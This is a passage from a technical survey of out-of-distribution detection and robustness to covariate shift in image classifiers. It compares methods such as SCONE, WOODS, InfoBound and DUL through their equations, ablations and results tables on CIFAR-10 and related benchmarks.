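FSCD, the 2025 contrastive method, adds the terms in the opposite order. It first trains the classifier with auxiliary outliers and a rejection class, then fine-tunes it on perturbed copies of the known images. The fine-tuning loss pulls each copy towards its original and pushes both away from the outliers. In an ablation on a full-spectrum test with handwritten digits, the first stage alone did poorly. Perturbing either the images or their features during fine-tuning improved the results, and perturbing both worked best. Removing noisy directions from the features, without the contrastive loss, helped only slightly.

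The contrastive loss was thus the part that mattered, but it has two effects. It makes the features consistent under perturbation, like a covariate-shift penalty, and it separates known inputs from outliers, like outlier exposure. Switching it off removes both effects, so the ablation does not separate them. FSCD also missed more of the outliers that differ greatly from the training data, possibly because the simulated shifts were too broad. For example, they include rotation, which can turn a 6 into a 9.

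Non-semantic exploration (NsED) comes closest to testing the effect of restyled images without a pairwise penalty. Fang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection with non-semantic exploration*, use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. They treat the strength of each wave (its amplitude) as style and its position (its phase) as content. To restyle an image, NsED keeps the phases and mixes the amplitudes with those of nine other training images:

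$$A'(x) = \gamma\Big[\beta_0 A(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{9} \beta_j A(x_j)\Big] + (1-\gamma)A(x),$$

where the weights $\beta$ sum to 1. Ten gradient steps adjust these weights to make the restyled image $x'$ as hard to classify as possible. The classifier then trains on both images:

$$\min_\theta \; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x')\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big].$$

The loss only trains the classifier to label both images correctly. It has no term that compares them, so their features and energies may still differ.

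With CIFAR-10 as the known set, Fang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 87.7% across six detectors and six sets of outliers when they weighted original and restyled images equally. The average was 83.3% with restyled images only and 81.3% with original images only. The least effective detector again inflated the gain over original images only, though less than on VLCS. The AUROC of the other five detectors rose by 4.7 points on average, and that of the energy score rose from 86.7% to 92.0%.

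The same ablation gives a rough idea of the noise. Setting $\gamma = 0$ leaves every image unaltered, so it should be equivalent to training only on the original images. However, it scored 79.8%, while training only on the originals scored 81.3%. This gap of about 1.6 points is small compared with the gain on CIFAR-10, but it is twice the average gain of 0.8 points on CIFAR-100.

The benchmark is a clean test, where a loss of sensitivity to style could have lowered the scores. On CIFAR-10, restyling raised the scores for every set of outliers, with the largest gain for house numbers. On CIFAR-100, all six detectors got worse at flagging handwritten digits, by 2.2 to 13.6 points, and better at flagging textures. Lower sensitivity to style could explain the result for digits on CIFAR-100, but it would not predict that the same digits became easier to detect on CIFAR-10.

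### Matching gradients across domains and classes

Dualistic meta-learning changes how the network trains instead of comparing images or features. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a detector that has one yes-or-no classifier per known class and treats an input as unknown if every classifier rejects it. Each classifier is trained on few positive examples and many varied negative ones, so its boundary tends to lie too close to the positives. It may therefore reject inputs from its own class when the domain changes.

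Their method, MEDIC, looks for parameters at which a training step that helps one group of images also helps the others. Take photographs of dogs ($F_1$) and elephants ($F_2$), and sketches of dogs ($G_1$) and elephants ($G_2$), and let each symbol also stand for the loss on that group. The method takes a step on $F_1$ and $G_2$, and then asks how well the updated network does on $F_2$ and $G_1$. To a first approximation, this adds the following term to the ordinary losses:

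$$-\alpha\beta\,\big(\nabla F_1 + \nabla G_2\big)\cdot\big(\nabla F_2 + \nabla G_1\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the weight on the second pair. The dot product of two gradients is positive when they point in similar directions, so the term rewards agreement between them.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four dot products. Two of them compare the same class across domains, such as $\nabla F_1 \cdot \nabla G_1$ for dogs in photographs and sketches, and act as a covariate-shift penalty. The other two compare different classes within a domain and balance the boundaries between classes. All four have the same weight, $\alpha\beta$, so setting $\alpha\beta$ to zero switches off both effects.

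Wang and colleagues report that MEDIC recognises unknown classes in new domains better than earlier methods and remains competitive at ordinary classification. The MADOD experiments, an outside test of the original 2023 version, were less favourable. MEDIC's AUROC on PACS was 77.0%, below the 80.1% for ordinary training with its best detector, but it was 0.8 points higher on VLCS and 8.8 points higher on ColoredMNIST.

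### The missing comparison

A clean test of the penalty needs versions with and without the outlier term, and a version that uses the same altered images without a penalty. No study ran all of these versions.

| Method | Ordinary training | Penalty without outliers | Outliers without penalty | Both | Altered images without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODIUM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
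| Nuisance-aware detection | Yes | Only with reweighting | No | No | No |
| MADOD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature-space semantic invariance | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| FSCD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| NsED | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters because a penalty on restyled images also exposes the network to more images. In SODIUM, the cross-entropy uses only the originals, and the restyled copies of known images enter only through $R_{\text{DG}}$. The version without $R_{\text{DG}}$ or $R_{\text{OOD}}$ is therefore never trained on generated images. The penalty raises DDU's AUROC on PACS by 17.4 points, but part of that gain may come from the greater variety of images, and training the network to label the copies might have produced that part just as well. This is a serious possibility because NsED gained 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 that way, although the tests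 differ too much for a direct comparison.

Comparing three networks could isolate the effect of the penalty. The first would ignore the generated copies, the second would learn to label them, and the third would learn to label the same copies with the penalty applied. Any advantage of the third network over the second could be attributed to the penalty. According to the theory, that advantage should appear in how far the energies of known inputs move when the domain changes.

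## Experiments with unlabelled mixtures of shifted and unknown inputs

Redrawn images and generated outliers only approximate the inputs a classifier receives in deployment. WOODS and SCONE instead learn directly from those inputs, which are unlabelled. Scoring such a method requires knowing which inputs are shifted and which are outliers, but a real stream of inputs doesn't have these labels. The experiments therefore simulate the stream by mixing benchmark data sets in proportions the experimenter chooses.

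For SCONE's main experiment, Bai and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in half and keep the labels for only one half. They mix the unlabelled half with CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, which serve as the covariate-shifted inputs, and outliers from another data set, such as SVHN's house numbers. The mixture is 40% clean images, 50% noisy images and 10% outliers. Training starts from a network that can already classify CIFAR-10, and each step uses 128 labelled images and 128 images from the mixture.

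(The captions of the main results tables reverse the proportions, giving 50% outliers and 10% noisy images. The text is probably right, because SCONE's SVHN figures there are identical to those in the margin experiment, whose caption agrees with the text.)

### What the margin buys

With SVHN as the outliers, Bai and colleagues varied SCONE's energy margin from 0, which gives WOODS, to −50. All figures are percentages.

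| Margin | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on clean images | FPR95 | Share of mixture flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 58.5 |
| −1 | 55.6 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 57.5 |
| −2 | 58.5 | 95.0 | 3.2 | 55.5 |
| −10 | 84.7 | 94.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| −20 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| −50 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 19.2 | 16.2 |

Lowering the margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images by 31.9 points but also let through five times as many outliers. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came between −2 and −10, and no values in between were tested. Lowering the margin below −10 made detection worse without improving accuracy.

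The last column shows that without a margin, the detector flags 58.5% of the mixture, although only 10% of it is outliers. If it catches every outlier and flags 5% of the clean images, it must also flag about 93% of the noisy ones. With a margin of −10, the flagged share drops sharply to 17.3%. Bai and colleagues choose the margin by looking for this drop, which has the advantage of requiring no labels.

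However, the 31.9-point gain over WOODS overstates the benefit. Ordinary training classifies 75.1% of the noisy images correctly, and about 22 of the points only recover accuracy that WOODS lost relative to it. The improvement over ordinary training is 9.6 points.

On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants as outliers, the margin raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3%. It also raised FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%, so detection worsened by nearly as much as accuracy improved. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, where altered digits were the shifted inputs and clothes were the outliers, the margin raised accuracy on the altered digits from 88.1% to 96.5% and lowered FPR95 from 0.19% to 0.02%. Detection may not have suffered in this experiment because clothes are easy to tell from digits.

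Gaussian noise is also the shift for which the margin helped most. Bai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 19 kinds of corruption, and on average the margin raised accuracy by 8.6 points and FPR95 by 6.0 points. For snow, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.9% and FPR95 from 2.4% to 13.2%. For defocus blur, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, while FPR95 rose from 0.9% to 11.2%. When the network already handles a shift well, the margin can add little accuracy but can still make detection worse.

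SCONE gave a smaller gain under changes of style than under noise. On PACS, it averaged 86.4% accuracy in the new domain, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. It was much more accurate than ordinary training on cartoons and slightly less accurate on photographs and sketches.

### Changing the proportions

The next experiment kept outliers at 10% and varied the share of noisy images.

| Noisy share of mixture | WOODS, noisy accuracy | SCONE, noisy accuracy | WOODS, FPR95 | SCONE, FPR95 |
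|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4 | 76.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 73.7 | 78.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 65.6 | 80.7 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 52.8 | 84.7 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| 90% | 52.8 | 86.2 | 1.8 | 13.7 |

More noisy images hurt WOODS and help SCONE. The cost in detection behaves differently, since most of it is already there at a noisy share of 10%. (The paper is ambiguous about whether the margin was −10 in every row or chosen afresh for each.)

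The share of outliers in the mixture also affects results. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee for WOODS whose error term is proportional to $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the proportion of outliers, so the guarantee requires more data when outliers are rare. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* also names the ratio as an important factor in its plant experiments. In *InfoBound*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the outliers from 10% to 50% of the mixture, with noisy images fixed at 50%, lowered SCONE's FPR95 from 10.9% to 6.6% but also lowered its accuracy on noisy images from 84.7% to 81.1%. Outliers are presumably scarce in most real streams, which would make detection harder.

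### The baselines

Bai and colleagues compared SCONE with methods built for only one of the two tasks. One of these, Mixup, trains a classifier on weighted averages of two images and their labels. The figures are again for noisy CIFAR-10 images and SVHN outliers, and every method uses the energy score.

| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on clean images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
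| Ordinary training | 75.1 | 94.8 | 35.6 | 91.0 |
| Mixup | 79.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 18.8 |
| IRM | 77.9 | 90.9 | 63.7 | 90.7 |
| V-REx | 76.9 | 91.4 | 55.9 | 91.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6 | 94.7 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| Energy loss | 20.7 | 90.2 | 0.9 | 99.8 |
| WOODS | 52.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 99.5 |
| SCONE | 84.7 | 94.7 | 10.9 | 97.8 |

IRM and V-REx have AUROCs within 0.3 points of ordinary training, so their poor FPR95 makes them look worse at detection than they are. Mixup does fail at detection, since its AUROC of 18.8% means that images of house numbers usually got lower energies than CIFAR-10 images.

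The comparison is hardly fair to IRM and V-REx. Both need several domains, but CIFAR-10 is a single data set, and the implementation notes give penalty weights of 100 and 10 but no division into domains. SCONE was also trained on the unlabelled mixture of noisy images and house numbers, while IRM and V-REx were not. The table is therefore weak evidence about how covariate-shift penalties affect detection.

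Outlier exposure and the energy loss did train on the mixture, and treated all of it as outliers. Because 90% of the mixture shows known classes, the classifier learned to be uncertain about noisy images of cars as well as house numbers. This contamination may not be the only cause of the two methods' poor accuracy, since outlier exposure also lowered accuracy under covariate shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, where the outliers were not mixed with known classes.

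The result also depends on which outliers are used. With close-ups of textures in place of house numbers, WOODS classified 83.1% of the noisy images correctly, and SCONE's margin raised this to 85.6% and lowered FPR95 from 39.1% to 37.2%. With LSUN-C, a set of cropped scene photographs, SCONE's FPR95 was 10.2%, worse than the 8.3% from ordinary training, even though SCONE had trained on outliers from that set.

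### A threshold that ignores the noisy images

Bai and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of clean test images, and both FPR95 and AUROC compare the outliers with clean images only. Noisy images affect only accuracy, which counts all of them, including those the detector would reject. The detection scores are therefore the same whether a detector flags or accepts a noisy image, such as a car in snow. WOODS's FPR95 of 2.1% looks excellent partly for this reason.

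Zhu and colleagues made the missing measurement and found that, at the same kind of threshold, SCONE accepts 62.1% of the noisy images when the outliers are house numbers. It flags the other 38%, compared with 5% of clean images. Counting flagged images as failures lowers SCONE's accuracy on noisy images from 84.7% to 59.0%. This is probably still a large improvement over WOODS, which flags 93% of noisy images by a rough estimate, but Zhu and colleagues report the measure only for SCONE and their own method.

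### A graph of similar images

The first successor, from 2024, replaces the energy margin with a contrastive loss. Wang and Li, in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, treat every altered copy of every image, labelled or not, as a point in a graph. The weight of the edge between two copies $x$ and $x'$ is

$$w_{xx'} = \eta_u\, w^{(u)}_{xx'} + \eta_l\, w^{(l)}_{xx'} .$$

The first term is the probability that random changes, such as cropping, blurring and recolouring, produce both copies from one original. The second is the probability that they produce the copies from two labelled images of the same class. The first term can connect a noisy image of a car to a clean one even though the noisy image has no label.

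The method then looks for short feature vectors that reproduce the graph. If $\tilde A$ is the normalised matrix of edge weights and the rows of $F$ are the features (up to a scaling), it minimises $\lVert \tilde A - FF^\top \rVert^2$. The matrix is far too large to factorise directly, but a contrastive loss has the same solution. Leaving out the weights, this loss is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z \cdot z^{+}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(z \cdot z^{-})^2\big],$$

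where $z$ and $z^+$ are the features of a connected pair and $z^-$ belongs to a random image. A connected pair with a dot product of 0.9 contributes −1.8, while a random pair at 0.5 adds 0.25. Wang and Li train on this loss for 1,000 epochs from scratch, fine-tune for 20 on the labelled images, and score new inputs by their distance to nearby training features.

They work out a small case by hand, in which a classifier learns angels and tigers from sketches, then has to recognise them in paintings and reject a panda. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a random change links two images of the same class in different styles, and $\beta$ the probability that it links two images of different classes in the same style. With three features, one is common to all the angels and tigers, one identifies the panda, and the third separates either the classes or the styles, whichever division is stronger.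 If $\tfrac{9}{8}\alpha > \beta$, the third feature separates angels from tigers, and the classifier works on paintings. Otherwise it separates sketches from paintings, and the classifier cannot tell angels from tigers. With $\alpha = 0.03$, for instance, the classifier succeeds at $\beta = 0.02$ and fails at $\beta = 0.04$. Without labels the condition would be $\alpha > \beta$, so in this example the labels help only a little. Success depends mostly on the random changes, which have to link images across styles more often than across classes.

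Across five outlier sets, the graph method lowered the average FPR95 from SCONE's 19.3% to 11.0%. Both methods averaged 84.1% accuracy on noisy images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.4% to 92.8%. FPR95 fell from 37.2% to 12.1% on textures but rose from 37.6% to 41.0% on Places scenes. On ImageNet-100, the graph method beat SCONE on both measures, with 72.6% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 21.0%, though WOODS detected outliers better.

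It is unclear how much of this comes from the graph, because the method also trains for far longer, applies stronger random changes to its images and uses a distance score instead of energy. The method is sensitive to its two weights. Over the eight settings that Wang and Li tried with texture outliers, accuracy on noisy images ranged from 60.6% to 81.9% and FPR95 from 12.1% to 52.2%. They chose the setting with the highest accuracy on clean validation images, which in this case also had the best FPR95.

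### InfoBound's two terms

Zhu and colleagues attribute SCONE's loss of detection to its margin. A snowy car's features lie close to those of an ID input, so a wide enough margin keeps the car from being flagged as unknown. The same margin also keeps a deer from being flagged if its features happen to lie just as close.

InfoBound therefore tries to sort the unlabelled inputs first. It labels those above an energy threshold as outliers and the rest as known, and then adds two terms to the cross-entropy. The first acts on features:

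$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{id}} \cdot z_{\text{out}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{id}} \cdot z_{\text{cov}}\big].$$

Here $z_{\text{id}}$ comes from labelled images, $z_{\text{out}}$ from presumed outliers and $z_{\text{cov}}$ from presumed known inputs. If the average similarities are 0.3 and 0.6, the term is 0, and if training moves them to 0.1 and 0.8, it falls to −0.6. Unlike SCONE, InfoBound has a term that directly pulls shifted inputs towards clean ones, so it is a covariate-shift penalty in the plain sense.

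The second term acts on energy, with a learned slope $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,bE}}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\Big[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-bE}}\Big].$$

It raises the energy of presumed outliers and lowers that of everything else, including presumed shifted inputs.

Zhu and colleagues derive the first term as a way to lower the mutual information between known and unknown content, but the derivation does not work. They turn each feature vector into probabilities and bound the mutual information by $z_{\text{in}} \cdot z_{\text{out}}$ plus the off-diagonal entries of a joint distribution. Those entries sum to $1 - z_{\text{in}} \cdot z_{\text{out}}$, so the bound is always 1, however small the dot product becomes. Under their definition, separating the features can even raise the mutual information, from 0 when both vectors are (1, 0) to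 $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when one is (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Another of their theorems, read literally, implies that InfoBound makes no errors on shifted inputs, but they report an accuracy of about 84%. The feature term is better understood as an ordinary contrastive loss, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

Three outlier sets appear in the experiments for all of these methods. The two accuracy columns are averages over the three.

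| Method | Noisy accuracy | Clean accuracy | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, LSUN-C | FPR95, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1 | 94.8 | 35.6 | 8.3 | 52.8 |
| WOODS | 70.9 | 94.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 39.1 |
| SCONE | 84.9 | 94.1 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 37.2 |
| Graph method | 84.6 | 92.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| InfoBound | 84.7 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 35.2 |

InfoBound recovers most of the detection performance lost with SCONE and keeps SCONE's accuracy. The graph method detects even better, but its accuracy on clean images is about two points lower. Zhu and colleagues did not run the graph method, so the last two rows come from separate papers.

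InfoBound's clearer advantage is on the measure that counts noisy images as known. With house numbers as outliers, it accepts 86.0% of the noisy images where SCONE accepts 62.1%, and it both accepts and correctly classifies 76.8% of them, against 59.0%. It also had a lower FPR95 than SCONE for 18 of the 19 corruptions. (Its row for reduced contrast matches WOODS's row in the SCONE paper to the last digit on all four measures, so that one may be a copying slip.)

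### Where the accuracy comes from

Zhu and colleagues also switched the two terms off. The figures are averages over the same three outlier sets.

| Terms used | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.4 | 21.9 |
| Energy term only | 83.5 | 24.0 |
| Feature term only | 84.7 | 15.0 |
| Both | 84.7 | 14.0 |

The feature term accounts for nearly all of the improvement in detection. As in FSCD, it both pulls shifted inputs toward the in-distribution data and pushes outliers away, so the ablation cannot separate the two effects.

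The first row uses neither term, so its loss is plain cross-entropy on clean labelled images. Surprisingly, its accuracy on noisy images is already 83.4%, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary baseline. InfoBound gains 9.6 points over that baseline, of which its two terms account for 1.3. SCONE's average of 84.9% is only 1.5 points above the first row.

Zhu and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using averages over each batch. If noisy images pass through the network during training, they change those averages even when no loss acts on them. The sweep over proportions fits this idea. When Zhu and colleagues repeated it with InfoBound, accuracy was within one point of SCONE's at every noisy share from 0% to 90%, although the two objectives treat the noisy images in opposite ways. If this explanation is right,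 SCONE's margin mainly stops the WOODS objective from undoing an improvement that exposure to noise alone would have brought.

Their ImageNet-100 results point the same way. Plain fine-tuning classified 85.0% of the noisy images correctly, SCONE 81.9% and InfoBound 85.0%. Both methods did detect outliers much better than plain fine-tuning, with an FPR95 of 9.9% for SCONE and 5.2% for InfoBound against 43.1% for the energy score. (SCONE's own paper has 65.3% and 27.1% for what is nominally the same task. The two groups trained for different lengths of time and at different learning rates, so their ImageNet-100 figures don't belong in one table.)

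### What the mixture gives away

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the outliers in the mixture and the test come from the same data set, and each outlier set has its own network. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call this the stationary setting, as opposed to a non-stationary one in which the test contains different outliers. Detecting outliers here is close to ordinary classification with house numbers as an eleventh class, so the FPR95 of 2.1% for WOODS gives little indication of how the same network would treat deer.

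The type of shift is also the same in training and testing. For example, the network is both trained and tested on images with Gaussian noise. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the unlabelled shifted data have the same distribution as the shifted test data. This is reasonable if a car maker collects pictures all winter and retrains the network before the next winter, but not if the cars encounter snow before the network has been trained on it. Naiknaware and colleagues adapt SCONE to data streams that keep changing.

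A less obvious problem is that only images of the ten known CIFAR-10 classes have added noise in the mixture, so a detector could learn to treat noise as a sign of a known class. In practice, shifts such as snow affect unknown objects too. Wang and Li came closer to this situation by training on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and using the other half, with the same noise, as outliers. Accuracy on noisy known images was 88.2%, higher than the 80.1% to 86.8% they got with five other outlier sets. But they report no detection figures for this experiment, and according to their theory a shared style can make outliers either easier or harder to separate.

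They do report detection figures for Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles. The classifier learns 25 classes in one style, such as product photographs, and the mixture contains those classes and 40 unknown ones, all in another style, such as clip art. The graph method had an average FPR95 of 12.0%, against 23.3% for the best earlier method on that measure, but its accuracy on the known classes was slightly lower, at 63.9% against 65.6%. Known and unknown objects in the mixture share the same style, so a detector cannot separate them by style alone. This is the most convincing of the mixture experiments on detection, though it still assumes that the mixture contains the unknown classes used in the test.

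Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing real weather. They trained an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects within a picture, on driving scenes in clear or overcast conditions. For the mixture they added 20 unlabelled scenes with rain, fog, snow or partial cloud and 20 pictures from MS-COCO, a general photograph collection. InfoBound's FPR95 was 24.8%, compared with 50.0% for the best competing method. In a follow-up with a larger network, two pictures of each kind cut FPR95 from 17.6% to 4.1%, slightly better than the 4.4% with twenty. A network can hardly learn what unknown objects look like from two photographs, but it may well learn to tell MS-COCO photographs from pictures taken from a car.

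## Direct comparisons with other regularisers

Most alternatives to a covariate-shift penalty are designed only to improve detection, so any change in the classifier's error on shifted inputs is a side effect. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on error under covariate shift, also measured this side effect. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with either outlier exposure or the energy loss, using five weights for each, and measured the error on images with Gaussian noise and the FPR95 for semantic outliers. All figures except the weights are percentages.

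| Weight of outlier exposure | Error on noisy images | FPR95 | Weight of energy loss | Error on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 35.2 | 0 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| 0.0005 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 15.5 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 0.01 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 24.4 | 6.1 |

The two FPR95 figures in the top row are for the same network. They differ because the left half of the table uses the softmax score and the right half uses the energy score.

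Outlier exposure and the energy loss both improved detection but reduced accuracy, and the trade-off varied greatly with their weights. For outlier exposure, the smallest weight lowered FPR95 by 27 points and raised the error by 4. Increasing that weight a thousandfold lowered FPR95 by only another 2.8 points and raised the error by another 5. For the energy loss, a weight of 0.001 lowered FPR95 by 7 points and raised the error by 0.8, whereas going from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered FPR95 by 2 points and raised the error by 8. The bottom row holds the usual default weights, so a comparison at default settings evaluates both losses where they reduce accuracy the most.

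(The sweep disagrees with the main experiment in the same paper. At the default weights, the main experiment has errors of 27.4% for outlier exposure and 21.0% for the energy loss, which reverses their order. Even the plain classifier's error is 12.7% there instead of 9.6%, although its standard deviation over five runs was only 0.6 points. Figures from the two experiments should not be mixed.)

### Marking outliers without changing the prediction

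Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about outliers, but this also makes it uncertain about noisy images of known classes, such as cars. Zhang and colleagues designed decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) to mark outliers without changing the class probabilities. DUL marks them with a second quantity, which it takes from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities.

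The network outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, whose sum $\alpha_0$ is called the strength. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$. With three classes, (180, 10, 10) and (18, 1, 1) both predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). But the first has a strength of 200 and the second 20, so the second distribution over class probabilities is wider. The standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.02 for the first and 0.07 for the second. Zhang and colleagues call this width distributional uncertainty. DUL measures it by the differential entropy $h$, which is about −5.6 for the first and −4.0 for the second.

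DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on known images and auxiliary outliers. In its usual form, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\lambda \max\big(0,\; h_0(x') + m - h(x')\big) + \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x') \log \frac{p_k(x')}{p_k^0(x')}\Big].$$

Here $h_0$ and $p^0$ are the original classifier's width and prediction for the same outlier. The first term keeps the known images correctly labelled. The second penalises any outlier whose width grows by less than a margin $m$. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the prediction near its original value. If fine-tuning moves an outlier from (180, 10, 10) to (18, 1, 1) and the margin is 1.5, the second term falls from 1.5 to zero before weighting, while the third stays at zero. Outlier exposure would instead have pushed all three probabilities towards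 one third.

(The paper lists a margin of 30 for CIFAR-10, which is out of reach. With ten classes the differential entropy cannot exceed −12.8, and known images average about −21. The second term therefore keeps pushing throughout training, and the weights, 0.3 for $\lambda$ and 2 for $\gamma$, decide where it stops.)

Since the prediction on outliers barely changes, the softmax score gains almost nothing from this training, and the detector has to use the width. In the ImageNet version, which uses the strength as the score, width and prediction are also not fully separate, because every $\alpha_k$ is kept at 1 or above. With 200 classes, an outlier that the original classifier classified as a dog with probability 0.9 needs a strength of at least 199/0.1 = 1,990 to keep that prediction. A known image with a top probability of 0.6 can have a strength as low as 498, and would then look more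 like an outlier than the real outlier does.

### DUL against the other losses

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used shrunken ImageNet photographs as auxiliary outliers and averaged FPR95 over six outlier test sets. POEM, one of the methods compared, selects the most informative auxiliary outliers for training. The prior network, an earlier Dirichlet method, pushes outliers towards a flat prediction. The two rows marked "prediction held" add DUL's third term to an older loss.

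| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on clean images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax score | 87.4 | 96.1 | 42.0 |
| Plain classifier, energy score | 87.4 | 96.1 | 32.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6 | 96.0 | 6.6 |
| Outlier exposure, prediction held | 87.4 | 96.1 | 29.6 |
| Energy loss | 79.0 | 96.1 | 3.6 |
| Energy loss, prediction held | 87.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| POEM | 78.9 | 94.3 | 3.3 |
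| Prior network | 85.5 | 95.7 | 4.3 |
| WOODS | 80.1 | 96.0 | 7.1 |
| SCONE | 78.8 | 96.0 | 7.0 |
| DUL | 88.0 | 96.0 | 5.9 |

DUL cut FPR95 from the plain classifier's 42.0% to 5.9% without losing accuracy on noisy images. Its accuracy was 0.7 points higher, but this is about the size of the variation between runs, so it isn't a clear improvement. Three methods had a lower FPR95. One of them, the prior network, lost less than two points of accuracy on noisy images, so the conflict between detection and accuracy looks milder than the outlier exposure results suggest.

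The most informative rows are those that add a term to hold the prediction fixed. Adding only this term to the energy loss recovered 8.4 points of accuracy and gave nearly the same result as DUL, without a Dirichlet distribution. This works because subtracting a constant from every logit raises the energy without changing the class probabilities. Outlier exposure can mark an outlier only by flattening the prediction, so holding the prediction fixed undid most of its gain in detection. Much of DUL's benefit therefore seems to come from protecting predictions, which other detection losses can also do if their score can change while the prediction stays fixed.

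SCONE's results in this comparison are weak evidence of how well it works, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that no covariate-shifted data were available during fine-tuning. SCONE was therefore trained without the noisy images of known classes on which it depends. They also used a margin of size 1, which made little difference in SCONE's own experiments. Unsurprisingly, SCONE performed about as well as WOODS. The experiment shows that DUL keeps its accuracy without shifted data, but not which method would do better if both were given such data.

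This experiment, like SCONE's, does not count false alarms on shifted images, and that gap matters more for covariate-shift penalties. DUL's third term compares the network with an earlier version of itself on outliers, but no term compares a known image with a shifted copy, so the width on known images still grows as noise increases. With DUL, the average width rose from −21.2 on clean images to −17.0 at a noise variance of 4 and −15.5 at a variance of 6; the ceiling is −12.8. This rise was substantial, though it was steeper without DUL. Zhang and colleagues regard high distributional uncertainty on shifted inputs as correct behaviour, but it would cause false alarms in a full-spectrum test.

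### The auxiliary outliers choose the damage

Across 15 kinds of corruption, rather than Gaussian noise alone, the average error was 23.6% for the plain classifier and 23.7% for DUL, compared with 32.4% for outlier exposure and 31.7% for the energy loss. The effect of outlier exposure varied widely by corruption. It raised the error under glass blur from 42.4% to 82.0%, hardly changed it for brighter images (5.1% to 5.8%), and slightly lowered it for images with reduced contrast.

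The choice of auxiliary outliers affected which corruptions raised the error. With TIN-597, another set of small photographs, outlier exposure raised the error under glass blur only to 52.0%. But it raised the error under heavy JPEG compression from 18.6% to 41.3%, compared with only 21.4% when the outliers were shrunken ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. A plausible explanation is that the auxiliary sets carry different traces of resizing and compression, and that the network learns to make less confident predictions on images with those traces. If so, part of the increase in error comes from a covariate shift between the known and auxiliary images. Penalising the network's sensitivity to image quality might reduce that increase, but this experiment did not include such a penalty.

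The size of the conflict also depended on the classes. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images from 56.0% to 45.5%, while DUL reached 56.3% and cut FPR95 from 74.6% to 12.5%. On 200 ImageNet classes, with the other 800 as auxiliary outliers, the conflict nearly disappeared, and so did most of the benefit. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and the softmax score's FPR95 from 58.2% to 53.6%. The energy loss made detection worse, with an FPR95 of 59.7%, compared with 51.9% for the plain classifier using the same score. DUL reached 49.1%, only 2.5 points better than the plain classifier's largest logit, which needs no extra training.

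### A second test of outlier exposure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* supports the main finding with other kinds of shift. The paper compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one with cross-entropy alone and one with outlier exposure at a weight of 0.5, using TIN-597 as the outliers. It measured accuracy on the 15 corruptions and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain photographs of the same kinds of object from other sources. STL-10 shares only nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the paper excluded its monkey images. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

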